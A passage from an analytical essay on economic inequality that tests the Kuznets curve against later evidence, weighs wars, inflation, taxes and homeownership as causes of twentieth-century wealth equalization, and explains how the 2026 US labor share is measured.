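Kuznets asked whether poor countries would repeat the pattern and warned that there is "danger in simple analogies". He worried that widening inequality might strain their politics until an authoritarian regime took over. According to Ravallion and Chen, the hypothesis received wide attention only around 1970, when economists in the new field of development economics were looking for theories about inequality. In an influential 1976 paper, Montek Ahluwalia compared income shares across countries at different levels of GDP per head and found the inverted U. Some people concluded that governments of poor countries need not worry about rising inequality, since it would reverse by itself.

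Piketty has suggested that Kuznets's followers were inclined to spread "the good news" from their leader. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, objects that this is condescending and that Kuznets went to great lengths to play down his results. The objection is fair to Kuznets, but it doesn't excuse those who dropped his qualifications, as some still do. UNU-WIDER's *Does the Kuznets Curve still matter 70 years on?*, an anniversary post from a United Nations research institute, calls the curve a "finding" and reverses the evidence by saying there were a few data points for the rise in inequality and none for the fall.

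### What the tests found

Ahluwalia's method compares different countries at one time, but the hypothesis is about what happens to one country over time. If middle-income countries are unequal for some other reason, such as how colonial powers distributed land, the comparison produces an inverted U even if no country has followed one. As time series for individual countries accumulated, several studies that Ravallion and Chen review found that the curve did not hold in general.

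Later work also questions the mechanism. Baymul and Sen, in *Was Kuznets Right?*, followed many countries from 1960 to 2012 and found that inequality falls when workers move into manufacturing, at any stage of development. Kuznets would have expected it to rise in the early stages. Temple and Ying, in *Life During Structural Transformation*, fitted a model to survey data from Malawi. In the model, wage inequality rises with development instead of following Kuznets's curve, although rural poverty falls greatly.

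China looks like the curve's greatest success, but Ravallion and Chen found that urbanization alone would not have produced its rise and fall in inequality. China's Gini coefficient was below 0.30 in 1981, climbed for most of the next three decades, peaked in 2008 and then declined, while hundreds of millions of people moved to cities or saw their villages become urban. Ravallion and Chen started from actual inequality in 1981 and calculated the effect of changes in the urban share alone, using each year's incomes. The resulting line is almost flat until the late 1990s and then slopes gently down. It has no hump, partly because Chinese incomes are more unequal in the countryside than in the city, the reverse of what Kuznets assumed.

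Inequality in China closely followed the ratio of urban to rural average income, with a correlation of 0.93. Ravallion and Chen think changes in farm policy are a more plausible cause of the swings in that ratio. They also point out that inequality had already peaked once, in 1994, and that someone writing a few years later could have concluded that China had passed its turning point. Surveys probably miss some of the income of China's rich, but estimates that add tax records turn at about the same dates. The case shows that a forecast can get the shape of a trend right even when the cause it predicted played almost no part.

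Morgan and Souza (2025), in *Distribution in late development*, estimate that inequality in Brazil declined between 1950 and 1964, during rapid growth and industrialization, when the Kuznets curve predicts that it should rise. A military coup ended that period, and inequality rose in the same decade. Morgan and Souza interpret this as the authoritarian outcome Kuznets had feared, and call it the "Kuznets curse".

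*Equality and Development* (Andreescu, Arias-Osorio and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison. In Germany, France and Britain, the average share of posttax income (income after taxes and government spending) going to the top 10% fell from over 50% in 1910 to under 25% in 1980. In Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South and Southeast Asia, the top 10% share is 50–55%, about where it was a century ago. Latin America is hard to reconcile with the curve because most of its people have lived in cities for decades, though much of Africa and South Asia may not have reached the turning point yet. These series can't test the first half of the curve. Income data before 1900 are so sparse that Andreescu and colleagues assume income inequality rose gradually over the nineteenth century, by analogy with wealth records from a few European countries.

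### The rise after 1980

Inequality has risen in rich countries since 1980, although the sector-shift model implied that it would stay low or drift lower because few farmers were left to move to other sectors. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that the top 10% share of pretax income in the United States is now close to its level in the early twentieth century, while taxes and transfers keep the posttax share well below that level. Economists dispute how large the American rise was. The European rebound is much smaller. In the Nordic group (Sweden, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands), the average posttax income of the top 10% was 16 times that of the bottom half in 1910, 2.4 times in 1990 and 3.5 times in 2025.

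The rise in American inequality is hard to reconcile with any expectation that mature economies settle at low inequality. Europe is weaker evidence against it, because most of the century's equalization has survived there. A shift out of farming cannot explain the rise in either place. More recent comparisons do not show the curve's downward slope either. A report quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth and Inequality* (2024) finds that among advanced economies, 10% more output per head goes with an approximately 3.5% higher Palma ratio (the income share of the top 10% divided by that of the bottom 40%).

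### Can the theory be rescued?

One defense of Kuznets keeps his method but drops the curve. Kanbur (2017), in *Structural Transformation and Income Distribution*, argues that the 1955 framework still gives insight into cases such as China. The economist James Galbraith holds that the framework's lasting message is that inequality comes from shifts between sectors, and that economies built on mining or plantations should be expected to follow other paths. This is probably the right way to read Kuznets, and it reflects better on him than the curve does, but it gives up the forecast that inequality will fall. If the path depends on each country's sectors, nobody can predict falling inequality without first forecasting those sectors and the pay in each.

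Another defense of the forecast is that new conditions kept inequality from falling. In UNU-WIDER's account, global finance and tax havens kept the return on capital high, informal work kept urban and rural pay apart, and nationalist politics crowded out demands for redistribution. Birdsall (2025), in *Global Headwinds to Kuznets’ Low-Inequality Transformation*, likewise blames plutocrats and populism, among other forces. These explanations may be true, but they rely on an auxiliary hypothesis, an added assumption that connects a theory to observations. Here the assumption is that inequality falls unless globalization intervenes. Kuznets's followers did not state that condition in advance, so it can explain why the forecast failed but does not make the forecast correct.

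Branko Milanovic, in *Introducing Kuznets waves*, argues that inequality moves in repeated waves and treats its rise since the late 1970s as the start of a second Kuznets curve. According to a review reposted as NTUC Phl's *Globalisation and inequality*, he thinks that before industrialization good times raised inequality until war or famine pushed incomes back to subsistence, and that technology, openness to trade and policy have driven the waves since. The publicity for his book claims that the waves can "predict inequality's future course". Dorling mocks this claim in *Review of Branco Milanovic's Global Inequality*.

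Technology, openness and policy cover most of what could change inequality, and each can raise or lower it. Without a rule for when a wave turns, any rise or fall would fit the theory. There has also been only one complete wave and part of another in the industrial era, which is very little evidence for a cycle. In Gawker's *Global Inequality Explained by Branko Milanovic*, Milanovic was reluctant to say what would happen over a hundred years.

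The wave theory mostly redescribes the data so far, but some of it can be tested. Milanovic says in the same interview that the new upswing resembles the old one because workers are moving again, this time into services, and because owners of new technology earn rents. If so, inequality should rise most where services have absorbed the most workers, but Baymul and Sen found that this movement had no discernible overall effect on inequality. Milanovic has also made forecasts that could fail. Shaviro (2016), in *Kuznets Waves of Rising and Falling Inequality?*, reports that he was fairly optimistic about other rich countries but saw a possible "perfect storm" of rising inequality in the United States, where concentrated income strengthens the political power of the rich and makes corrective policy less likely. That forecast is closer to claim 6 than to a wave, since it describes inequality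 that sustains itself.

### One standard for both forecasts

Kuznets thought that much of Marxian economics might be an overgeneralization from England in the first half of the nineteenth century, when inequality may have widened. He warned that his own paper risked the same error. Most of the equalization he had observed took place between 1913 and 1950 in a handful of countries, and people who treated it as a general law repeated the mistake he had attributed to Marx.

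If the rise in inequality after 1980 counts against Kuznets's forecast that inequality would fall, then the fall between 1914 and the 1970s counts against the forecast that capital would concentrate. If defenders of the Kuznets curve can make an exception for globalization, defenders of the concentration thesis can make one for wars, though a strict judge would accept neither exception after the fact. The failure of one forecast also doesn't confirm the other, because inequality may have no built-in direction, as Acemoglu and Robinson believe.

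The curve's failure weakens one part of the 1950s case against Marx. The fall in top shares counts against claim 6 only if growth itself caused the fall, rather than wars, inflation and taxes. The sector-shift model was the main reason to think growth was the cause.

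## Wars, inflation and taxes as causes of the twentieth-century equalization

Piketty attributes most of the fall in inequality between 1914 and the 1970s to the two world wars, the Depression, inflation and high taxes. Daniel Waldenström, a Swedish economist, thinks the main cause was that ordinary households bought homes and saved for pensions. Which of them is right affects how far defenders of claim 2, that ownership concentrates, can blame the wars for its failure in those decades.

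### A century of wealth in four countries

The table shows wealth in years of national income. The figures for France, Britain and the United States come from Piketty and Zucman and cover national wealth, which is private wealth plus the government's assets minus its debts. The Swedish series, which Waldenström (2021) describes in *Wealth and History*, covers private wealth only.

| Country | 1910 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 or later |
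|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Britain | 7.2 | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| United States | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Sweden | about 4.5 | roughly stable | roughly stable | above its 1910 level |

The British government owed large war debts by 1950, so national wealth fell further than private wealth. The British figure for 1910 may also be much too high. Jakob Madsen, an economist who rebuilt the series in 2019, puts prewar private wealth at about 4.5 years of income instead of 7. According to Waldenström, Madsen found that the older series included southern Ireland's wealth but not its income, counted some government securities twice, and switched to a different source in 1920. In the older series, British wealth falls by more than three years of income between 1913 and 1920, although neither saving nor growth changed enough to explain the drop.

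A similar revision for Germany lowers the prewar ratio from about 6 to 5, mainly by valuing farmland from tax records. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2025), which Piketty co-authored, uses the new German series but does not list Madsen's among the updated series it adopted. The size of the British fall is therefore unsettled. Waldenström himself still uses the older French figures.

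Economists agree more about who owned the wealth, at least in Europe. Around 1910 the richest 1% owned between 50% and 70% of private wealth in the countries Waldenström studies, and close to 70% in Britain. By the 1970s their share had fallen to 20–30%. According to Waldenström (2025), in *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation*, it is still a quarter or less in most of Western Europe. The American share has risen from around 25% in mid-century to 35–40% now, though economists dispute the size of the rise.

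Until about 1950, the share of wealth held by the richest 1% fell in France, Britain and Sweden, while the share of the richest 10% stayed fairly stable. Most of what the top 1% lost therefore went to the rest of the top 10%. The top 10% share fell substantially only after 1950. In France it went from 80–90% before the First World War to 50–60% in the 1980s, and Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and Piketty (2016), in *Accounting for Wealth Inequality Dynamics*, find that the gains went mostly to the middle 40%.

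The level of Sweden's top 1% wealth share depends on what counts as wealth. Including money hidden abroad raises the recent share from 18–22% to 22–26%, while including rights to future state pensions cuts it from about 20% to 10%. The long decline appears with either addition.

### How the largest fortunes shrank

Piketty and Zucman's data also allow a rough breakdown of the fall in French wealth relative to income between 1910 and 1950. Wealth was worth 7.5 years of income in 1910. Income then grew by about three quarters, so by 1950 the same wealth would have been worth only 4.2 years of income. New saving added 1.4 years, wartime destruction removed 1.3, and falling asset prices removed another 1.7, leaving wealth at 2.6 years of income in 1950.

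| In years of national income | France | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in 1910 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| The same wealth relative to 1950 income | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Saving, 1910–1950 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Wartime destruction | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Changes in asset prices | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Wealth in 1950 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

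Wartime destruction accounts for a little over a quarter of the fall in France and Germany, about 4% in Britain and none in the United States. Low saving and falling asset prices caused most of the fall in Europe. In the United States asset prices rose slightly, so the drop in the American top share must have had other causes.

Lost foreign assets were a large part of the European fall. In 1910 Britain's net foreign assets were worth almost two years of national income and France's more than one. By 1950 both were close to zero. These losses account for over a third of the British fall in the older series and at least a fifth of the French fall. The table already includes them, counting the sale of a foreign railway bond to pay for a war as negative saving and a default as a fall in price. Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu (2017) find in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to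 World War I* that the rich held almost all of the foreign assets, so the losses hit them hardest.

The effects of inflation mostly don't show up in a table of national wealth. Suppose a family owns bonds worth 1,000,000 that pay 3% a year, and prices rise by 10% a year for 20 years, ending 6.7 times as high. The family still receives 30,000 a year and gets its million back at the end, but the million buys only what 149,000 bought at the start. Even if the family lives on other income and reinvests all its interest at 3%, it ends up with only 268,000 in starting prices. At 5% inflation, the two figures are 377,000 and 681,000.

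Debtors gain what the bondholders lose. If the government issued the bonds, taxpayers owe less in real terms. The real value of a household's 100,000 interest-only mortgage falls to about 15,000. National wealth stays the same, but ownership becomes more equal if the rich hold most of the bonds.

Rent control reduced the value of houses without damaging them. If a landlord's rent stays at 1,000 while other prices triple, its purchasing power falls by two thirds, and buyers will pay much less for the building. Bauluz and colleagues find that housing's share of domestic capital in Britain and France rose over the long run, except between 1914 and 1970, when rent control and other policies kept it flat or lowered it slightly. Controls on moving money abroad probably had a similar effect by trapping savings in low-yielding domestic assets, but their contribution is harder to isolate.

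Such losses can reverse. In the older series, British asset prices fell relative to other prices by 1.9% a year between 1910 and 1950, or by more than half. They then rose by 0.9% a year until 1980 and 2.4% a year until 2010, which more than made up for the loss. If Madsen is right, part of the initial fall never happened. Yet the share of the richest 1% did not recover along with prices, so falling prices cannot fully explain a lasting equalization.

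Taxes are a better candidate for explaining the part of the equalization that lasted. Piketty notes that after the First World War, top income tax rates reached 80–90% in the largest economies, beginning with the United States. Suppose a fortune earns 5% a year, its owner reinvests everything, and the economy grows by 3% a year. Relative to the economy, the fortune would grow by about 80% over 30 years without tax, but shrink by more than 40% with an 80% tax on its income. A 40% estate tax at the end of the period would then leave it at a third of its original relative size.

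Few owners paid that much. The highest rates applied only to the highest incomes, and in many countries owners could postpone or avoid tax on rising asset prices. Waldenström co-wrote a survey which reports that high marginal tax rates and democracy are both associated with lower top shares over the long run. This correlation is consistent with taxes having a large effect, but governments often raised taxes in the same decades that they expanded schooling and pensions, so the effects are hard to separate.

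### Does leveling require violence?

The historian Walter Scheidel gives violence the largest role. In *The Great Leveler*, he argues that only four kinds of event have greatly reduced inequality across recorded history: wars that mobilize whole populations, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. He doubts that peaceful reform or economic growth has ever done as much. On this view, wars and crises destroyed the old fortunes in the twentieth century, and the taxes and regulations that followed kept new ones from replacing them.

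In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that democracies tax the rich heavily when voters believe the state has treated the rich too well. Mass conscription made the case for such taxes unusually persuasive. Governments sent millions of ordinary men to fight while owners of capital stayed at home and sometimes profited from war production, so campaigners could demand that the state conscript wealth as well as labor. Scheve and Stasavage find that top tax rates rose much more in countries that mobilized for the First World War than in those that did not, and that extending the vote had little effect by itself. The argument for conscripting wealth lost its force when armies stopped needing so many men.

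If they are right, wars and taxes are not independent causes, and adding up their separate effects would be misleading. Political self-correction would also be less dependable than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest, since voters in peacetime might tolerate a great deal of concentration. In that case, claim 6 would hold except in emergencies. Sweden is hard to reconcile with a strict version of this argument, because it fought in neither world war but eventually adopted some of the steepest taxes in the world.

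### Homes and pensions

Waldenström accepts that wars and taxes reduced many large fortunes but argues that they mattered less than the growth of new wealth below the top. Around 1900, wealth consisted largely of farmland and businesses, which a small elite owned. Since 1950, homes and funded pensions have grown from about a quarter of private wealth to about three quarters in the six countries he studies. Homeownership rose from perhaps 20–30% of households in 1900 to 50–70% by the late twentieth century. He attributes this broader ownership to the spread of the vote, education, labor rights and mortgage lending, which raised ordinary people's incomes and gave them ways to save.

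His main evidence is that between 1910 and 1980, top wealth shares fell while the wealth of the bottom 90% grew rapidly, and the wealth of the top 1% did not generally fall. He concludes that equalization came from the gains of the bottom 90%.

Comparing growth rates accurately describes what happened, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the richest 1% own 60 out of a total of 100, and 70 years later they own 100 out of 500. Their wealth has grown by two thirds and everyone else's has grown tenfold, so the share of the richest 1% has fallen from 60% to 20%. If their wealth had kept pace with the total, they would own 300. The comparison doesn't show whether taxes, war losses or their own spending account for the missing 200.

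His account also has a timing problem before 1950. By his own description, the people who caught up with the top 1% in the early decades were mostly well-paid workers who already had some wealth, and homeownership spread to broader groups only later. Home buying and pensions therefore fit the second half of the equalization much better than the first. War may also have helped bring about some of the reforms he credits. He cites work by Leander Heldring and co-authors, who found that bombing in the Second World War lowered wealth inequality in northern England and increased support for the Labour Party.

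The largest tax increases of the century fell on wages, which made it harder for ordinary people to save. The net effect of high taxes on wealth inequality is therefore less obvious than their effect on a single large fortune, unless one also counts the pensions and schooling they paid for.

He may understate the rise in wealth concentration since 1980. In his sample of six countries, the wealth of the top 1% grew by 4.3% a year between 1980 and 2010, while everyone else's grew by 3.1%, which he describes as almost as much. Over 30 years, that gap would raise a top share of 20% to about 26%.

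### The neutral countries

Countries that stayed out of the wars offer the most direct test. Waldenström points to Sweden and Spain, where top wealth shares fell much as they did in France, Germany and Britain. Spain is a poor example because it fought a devastating civil war from 1936 to 1939, but Sweden shows that a country can equalize without destruction on its own soil. The Swedish case doesn't rule out other shocks as causes, since Sweden went through wartime inflation and the Depression and raised its taxes.

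Switzerland also stayed neutral, but its history was different. Baselgia and Martínez (2022), in *Wealth-Income Ratios in Free Market Capitalism*, estimate that Swiss private wealth stayed close to five years of income throughout the twentieth century, then rose to 7.9 years by 2020, mainly because of capital gains, especially on housing. They attribute the high and stable ratio to the country's geopolitical position and capital-friendly policies. *Income and Wealth Concentration in Switzerland over the 20th Century* links stable top wealth shares to the lack of steeply progressive taxes and estate taxes.

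The contrast between Sweden and Switzerland suggests that policy mattered more than whether a country fought. But this is a comparison of only two countries, and it doesn't settle whether taxes or homeownership mattered more, because Switzerland also has one of the lowest homeownership rates in Europe. Scheidel's claim that only violence reduces inequality looks too strong given Sweden's experience. The claim that shocks and taxes were secondary everywhere also looks too strong, given the timing of the fall in inequality before 1950 and Switzerland's experience.

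### Were the wars outside the theory?

Even if shocks caused much of the early equalization, defenders of the thesis that capital tends to concentrate can set aside the years 1914–1945 only if the wars had causes unrelated to the concentration of wealth. An earthquake that destroyed a rich family's factories would not be evidence for or against the thesis, because concentrated wealth does not cause earthquakes.

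Piketty has weakened that defense. He wrote in 2025 that the two world wars can be analyzed as a consequence of tensions arising from the "intolerable inequality" within and between countries before 1914. The idea goes back to the English writer John Hobson, who argued that workers are too poor to buy what industry can produce, and the rich save more than they can profitably invest at home. In his account, the rich therefore invest abroad, governments seize colonies to protect those investments, and competition for colonies leads to war.

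Hauner and colleagues find support for several links in this chain. Income and wealth inequality in the belligerent countries was at a historical peak before the war. Foreign assets had grown relative to GDP and earned higher returns than similar domestic assets. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that direct political control made foreign investments less risky, which would give investors a reason to want colonies. But peaks that occur together do not show that one caused the other, and the final step from colonial competition to this particular war is the hardest to establish.

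In *Did inequality cause the First World War?*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) examines the same chain and rejects it. One objection, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* excerpts, is that Britain's main colonial rivals in the late nineteenth century were France and Russia. If competition for colonies were the main cause of war, Britain should have fought them then, but it did not, and in 1914 they were its allies. This is a serious problem for a simple version of Hobson's theory. Inequality could still have contributed in other ways, for example through the political influence of arms makers or fear of socialism at home, but those would need their own evidence.

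Milanovic points out that people widely discussed a possible great-power war before 1914, and that many Marxists expected monopolies and cartels to push governments toward conquest. War was part of these Marxists' theory, so their successors can't easily call it an outside disturbance. Ricardo and George made no such prediction, and the claim that ownership concentrates does not by itself imply one.

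If concentrated wealth did help cause the wars, claim 4 may have been right about the decades before 1914, but claim 6 fails, because concentration then set off the events that reversed it. Such self-correction would be horrifying and very unreliable. It would also differ from what Marx predicted, since he expected capitalism to end in crisis rather than survive with millions of new homeowners.

The answer can differ for destruction, inflation and taxes. Even if an assassination and diplomatic blunders caused the First World War, governments still chose whether to pay for it by taxing, borrowing or letting inflation erode their debts, and voters later decided whether to keep the taxes. Treating the destruction of French factories as an accident therefore does not automatically justify treating three decades of high peacetime tax rates the same way.

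This explanation also does not cover Europe since 1980. Large fortunes take generations to rebuild, so a slow recovery in the 1950s and 1960s proves little. But governments have since removed many of the controls and lowered top tax rates, and French wealth had climbed back to about six years of national income by 2010. In most of Western Europe, the richest 1% still own a quarter or less of their country's wealth, compared with more than half before 1914. American figures over the same period fit claim 2 better, although the wars had destroyed almost nothing in the United States.

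## How the labor share is measured and how far it has fallen

The best current evidence for claim 1, that capital's share of income rises, comes from the United States. Two widely reported measures of labor's share fell in 2026 to their lowest levels in many decades. The two measures differ by several points, and economists disagree about how much of the longer decline is due to how statisticians classify income.

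### How statisticians build the official figure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a quarterly labor share for nonfarm businesses. It adds employee pay to an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, then divides the total by the sector's output before subtracting depreciation.

To calculate the denominator, the BLS subtracts the output of farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households from GDP. Household output includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes. About 76% of GDP remains. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross value added* puts this remainder at $23.5 trillion for 2025, so each percentage point of the labor share equals about $235 billion a year.

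Employee pay includes wages and salaries, employers' contributions to benefit plans, and payroll taxes. Self-employment income is harder to classify because it combines pay for work with a return on capital, such as a plumber's van and tools, and no record separates the two. The BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. It makes no estimate for unpaid family workers.

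The labor share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and the price of output combined. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5% and productivity rose 2.1%. The labor share fell 1.6%, which implies that the price of the sector's output rose about 4%. Consumer prices rose less than that, so an hour's pay bought 1% more than a year earlier even though the labor share fell.

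### The 2026 figures

In September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In November it reported 53.0% for the third quarter and also called that the lowest in the series (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Both statements were correct when published because the agency had revised its data from 2021 onward between the two releases. The last column of the table converts the revised index, from the agency's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, into percentages.

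| Quarter | Labor share before the revision | Labor share after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | not yet published | 53.0% |

On consistent data, the share fell by about 0.4 points, although anyone comparing the two headlines would conclude that it had risen slightly. The agency plans to revise the third-quarter figure on December 8. Revisions of half a point are as large as a typical quarterly change, so it matters little which quarter set the record.

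The long decline is many times larger than the revisions. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Popular Information gives 63.9% for early 2000. On these numbers, labor has lost about 13 percentage points since the peak, about 11 of them since 2000.

### Why another official figure is below half

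In December 2026, newspapers reported that employee pay had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is the sum of all income earned in producing GDP, and in principle equals GDP. This measure therefore covers the whole economy, but it leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work. An invented economy with roughly American proportions shows how much the labor share depends on these choices.

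| Part of the economy | Output | Employee pay | Estimated pay of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 76 | 37 | 4 |
| Government and nonprofits | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Owner-occupied homes and farms | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 4 |

The BLS method gives 41/76, or 54%, and the other method gives 50/100, or 50%. Including government raises the second figure, because nearly all of the government's recorded output is pay. Including homes lowers it, because they yield rental value without employing anyone. Here the two effects cancel, so the whole gap comes from leaving out the self-employed.

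The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* puts employee pay at 49.5% of income in 1929, when records began. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) is therefore slightly wrong to report that 2026 is on track to be the first year on record in which less than half of income goes to workers. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) is closer in calling 2026 the only such year since 1929.

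The similarity to 1929 is also misleading because many more Americans then worked for themselves, often on farms, and this measure excludes their earnings. As people moved into paid jobs, employee pay could rise as a share of income even if they earned the same for their work. That share reached 58.4% in 1970, was still 56.6% in 2000, and had fallen to 50.9% by 2025 on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's revised figures.

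The employee pay share has fallen 7 points since 2000, compared with about 11 for the BLS measure. Part of the difference arises because the BLS divides by nonfarm business output, which is smaller than GDP. Income worth 1% of GDP is worth about 1.3% of nonfarm business output.

### Subtracting depreciation

Both measures are gross, so they count as income the money owners need to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose a company owns machinery worth 200 that loses 5% of its value each year. If it replaces a fifth of the machinery with computers that lose 20% a year, annual depreciation rises from 10 to 16.

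| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 16 |
| Net output | 90 | 84 |
| Wages | 63 | 58.8 |
| Owners' income after depreciation | 27 | 25.2 |
| Gross labor share | 63% | 58.8% |
| Net labor share | 70% | 70% |

The gross labor share falls by more than four points, but the owners don't gain at the workers' expense. The extra depreciation leaves both with about 7% less to spend.

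American companies have shifted toward computers and software, which wear out or become obsolete quickly. As Grossman and Oberfield recount, Benjamin Bridgman found in 2018 that the gross labor share was at a record low while the net share was still within its historical range. Rognlie found that the net share for nonfinancial corporations was also within its historical range.

Depreciation explains little of the recent decline in the labor share. Among nonfinancial corporations, the share fell by 6–7 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s, whether measured gross or net of depreciation. The two measures differ mainly in what happened earlier. The gross share was fairly stable until 2000, whereas the net share rose between 1940 and 1980 and then lost much of that gain. The recent low level is therefore less unusual in the net share than in the gross share.

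The net labor share, which is closer to what people can spend, gives claim 1 less support over the long run. It rose for forty years and then fell back, which is weak evidence of a steady tendency toward capital.

### Software and other intellectual property

The Bureau of Economic Analysis used to treat software as something companies use up in production, like electricity. It now counts software and other intellectual property as investment. Suppose a company has $110 left after paying for inputs such as materials and electricity, and spends $10 of that on software and $65 on wages. Under the old rules its output is $100 and its labor share is 65%. Under the new rules its output is $110, so the same wages give it a labor share of 59%.

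Software spending has grown as a fraction of output, so the gap between the labor shares under the old and new rules has grown too. If that fraction had stayed constant, the change of rules would not have created a trend. In 2020, Dongya Koh and co-authors recalculated the share under the old rules and found that it was still rather low, but well within the range of the past century.

Andrew Atkeson reached a similar result for corporations by counting as capital income only what they pay to investors and in corporate taxes. This treats all investment as a current expense, so the change in the rules for software can't affect the measure. But if a profitable company cuts its dividend to build a factory, measured capital income falls and labor's measured share rises, even though workers earn no more. During an investment boom, the measure could therefore hide a real shift of income toward owners.

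The old rules make it easier to compare decades, but they aren't obviously more accurate, since companies use software for years. Karabarbounis, in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, points out that spending on brands, marketing and staff training also brings in income later, and that official statistics still treat it as a current cost. Counting it as investment would probably make the measured fall in labor's share larger. Because software depreciates fast, the corrections for software and depreciation overlap, and adding them together would count part of the effect twice.

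### The self-employed

Assuming that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees can exaggerate a decline in the labor share. Suppose eight employees earn 50 each, two self-employed people earn 30 each, and profits are 200, for a total income of 660. The BLS method counts each self-employed person's labor income as 50, which gives a labor share of 500/660, or 76%. If the two retire and nobody replaces them, the share becomes 400/600, or 67%, a drop of 9 points. If all of their actual earnings were counted as labor income instead, the drop would be only 3 points.

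Michael Elsby and co-authors tried several other methods in 2013. They attributed about a third of the decline in the official labor share by then to the agency's method combined with the shrinking role of self-employment. Karabarbounis's estimates suggest that the choice of assumption has mattered less since 2000. The table gives his trends in points per decade.

| Measure | 1929–1951 | 1952–1975 | 1976–1999 | 2000–2022 |
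|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employed income divided as in the rest of the economy | +1.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Whole economy, self-employed people earn as much as employees | −3.4 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Corporations only | −1.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −3.6 |
| Without housing | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Without government | +3.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2.3 |

Before 1951, whether labor's share rose or fell depends on how the self-employed are treated. Karabarbounis is not convinced that official counts of the self-employed from before the Second World War are reliable, so these early trends deserve little weight. After 2000, labor's share fell on every measure, by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points per decade, or roughly 5 to 8 points over the whole period.

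The table also suggests that most of the decline came after 2000, though this depends somewhat on where one divides the years. When Karabarbounis uses 1971–1995 and 1996–2022 instead, the median measure falls by 1.1 points per decade in the earlier period and 2.2 in the later one.

### Homes, business owners and pay in shares

National accountants treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and count the imaginary rent as capital income. Rognlie objects that this income goes mostly to workers. So if housing grows as a share of the economy, labor's share can fall even if no separate class of owners is gaining. The BLS measure already excludes owner-occupied homes, so they can't explain the decline it shows. In Karabarbounis's whole-economy figures, removing housing makes the fall in labor's share since 2000 slightly steeper.

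Some researchers look only at corporations, which avoids the problems of imputed rent and self-employment income. But taxes can still distort the measured labor share by influencing whether owners take their income as salary or profit. Many smaller companies are pass-through businesses, whose profit is taxed on the owners' personal returns, and one common type, the S-corporation, is counted in the corporate sector. If a consultant's S-corporation has $500,000 left before paying its owner, the consultant can take it all as salary, or take $200,000 as salary and $300,000 as profit. The second choice lowers the measured labor share even though the work is the same.

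A 1986 tax reform gave American business owners more reason to take their income as profit rather than wages. Some companies with high labor shares also left the corporate sector by becoming partnerships. Matthew Smith and co-authors estimate that reclassification alone lowered the corporate labor share by 1.6 percentage points. Karabarbounis, citing a later version of their work, puts the effect of the reform at around 1 point. Both estimates are a modest part of the decline, but large enough to matter when comparing corporate shares across decades.

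In 2019, Smith and co-authors argued that as much as three quarters of pass-through profit is pay for the owner's work. Their evidence was that profits drop sharply after an owner retires or dies early. Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan think this income is better described as a return on "sweat equity", the value that owners have built up in a business through their own effort. Both accounts trace the income to the owner's work, but sweat equity is also an asset, so whether it counts as labor or capital income is partly a matter of definition.

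Pay in shares creates a similar problem in large companies. The national accounts record an engineer's stock options as pay only when they become taxable as ordinary income, which may be years after the company grants them. Karabarbounis cites a finding by Andrea Eisfeldt and co-authors that between a third and a half of stock options are taxed as capital gains instead, so they never count as pay. Eisfeldt and co-authors would count all share-based pay when companies grant it. This would always raise the measured labor share, but it would make the decline smaller only if such grants grew faster than other pay.

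One correction, however, makes the measured decline larger. American multinationals book some profits in low-tax countries, so US output excludes that income. Fatih Guvenen and co-authors reassigned these profits to the United States and found that the labor share fell by almost one percentage point more between 1987 and 2008. That would offset more than half of Smith's 1.6 points, although the two estimates cover different sectors and years.

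The level of the labor share also depends on how taxes on production are assigned. Karabarbounis gives the example of a restaurant with income of 100, of which 50 goes to wages, 10 to taxes on its building and vehicles, and 40 to the owner. The labor share is 50% if the taxes are assigned entirely to capital, which is how he describes the BLS approach, and 55% if they are split equally between labor and capital. He finds the equal split more appealing because a restaurant with more staff usually needs a larger building and more vehicles.

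### Is labor's share still within its historical range?

Bridgman, Rognlie, Koh and Atkeson all found that the labor share was low but not unprecedented. Their published series end in the 2010s, and the official nonfarm share has since fallen from an average of about 56.5% in 2017 to 53.0%, so their finding may not hold in 2026.

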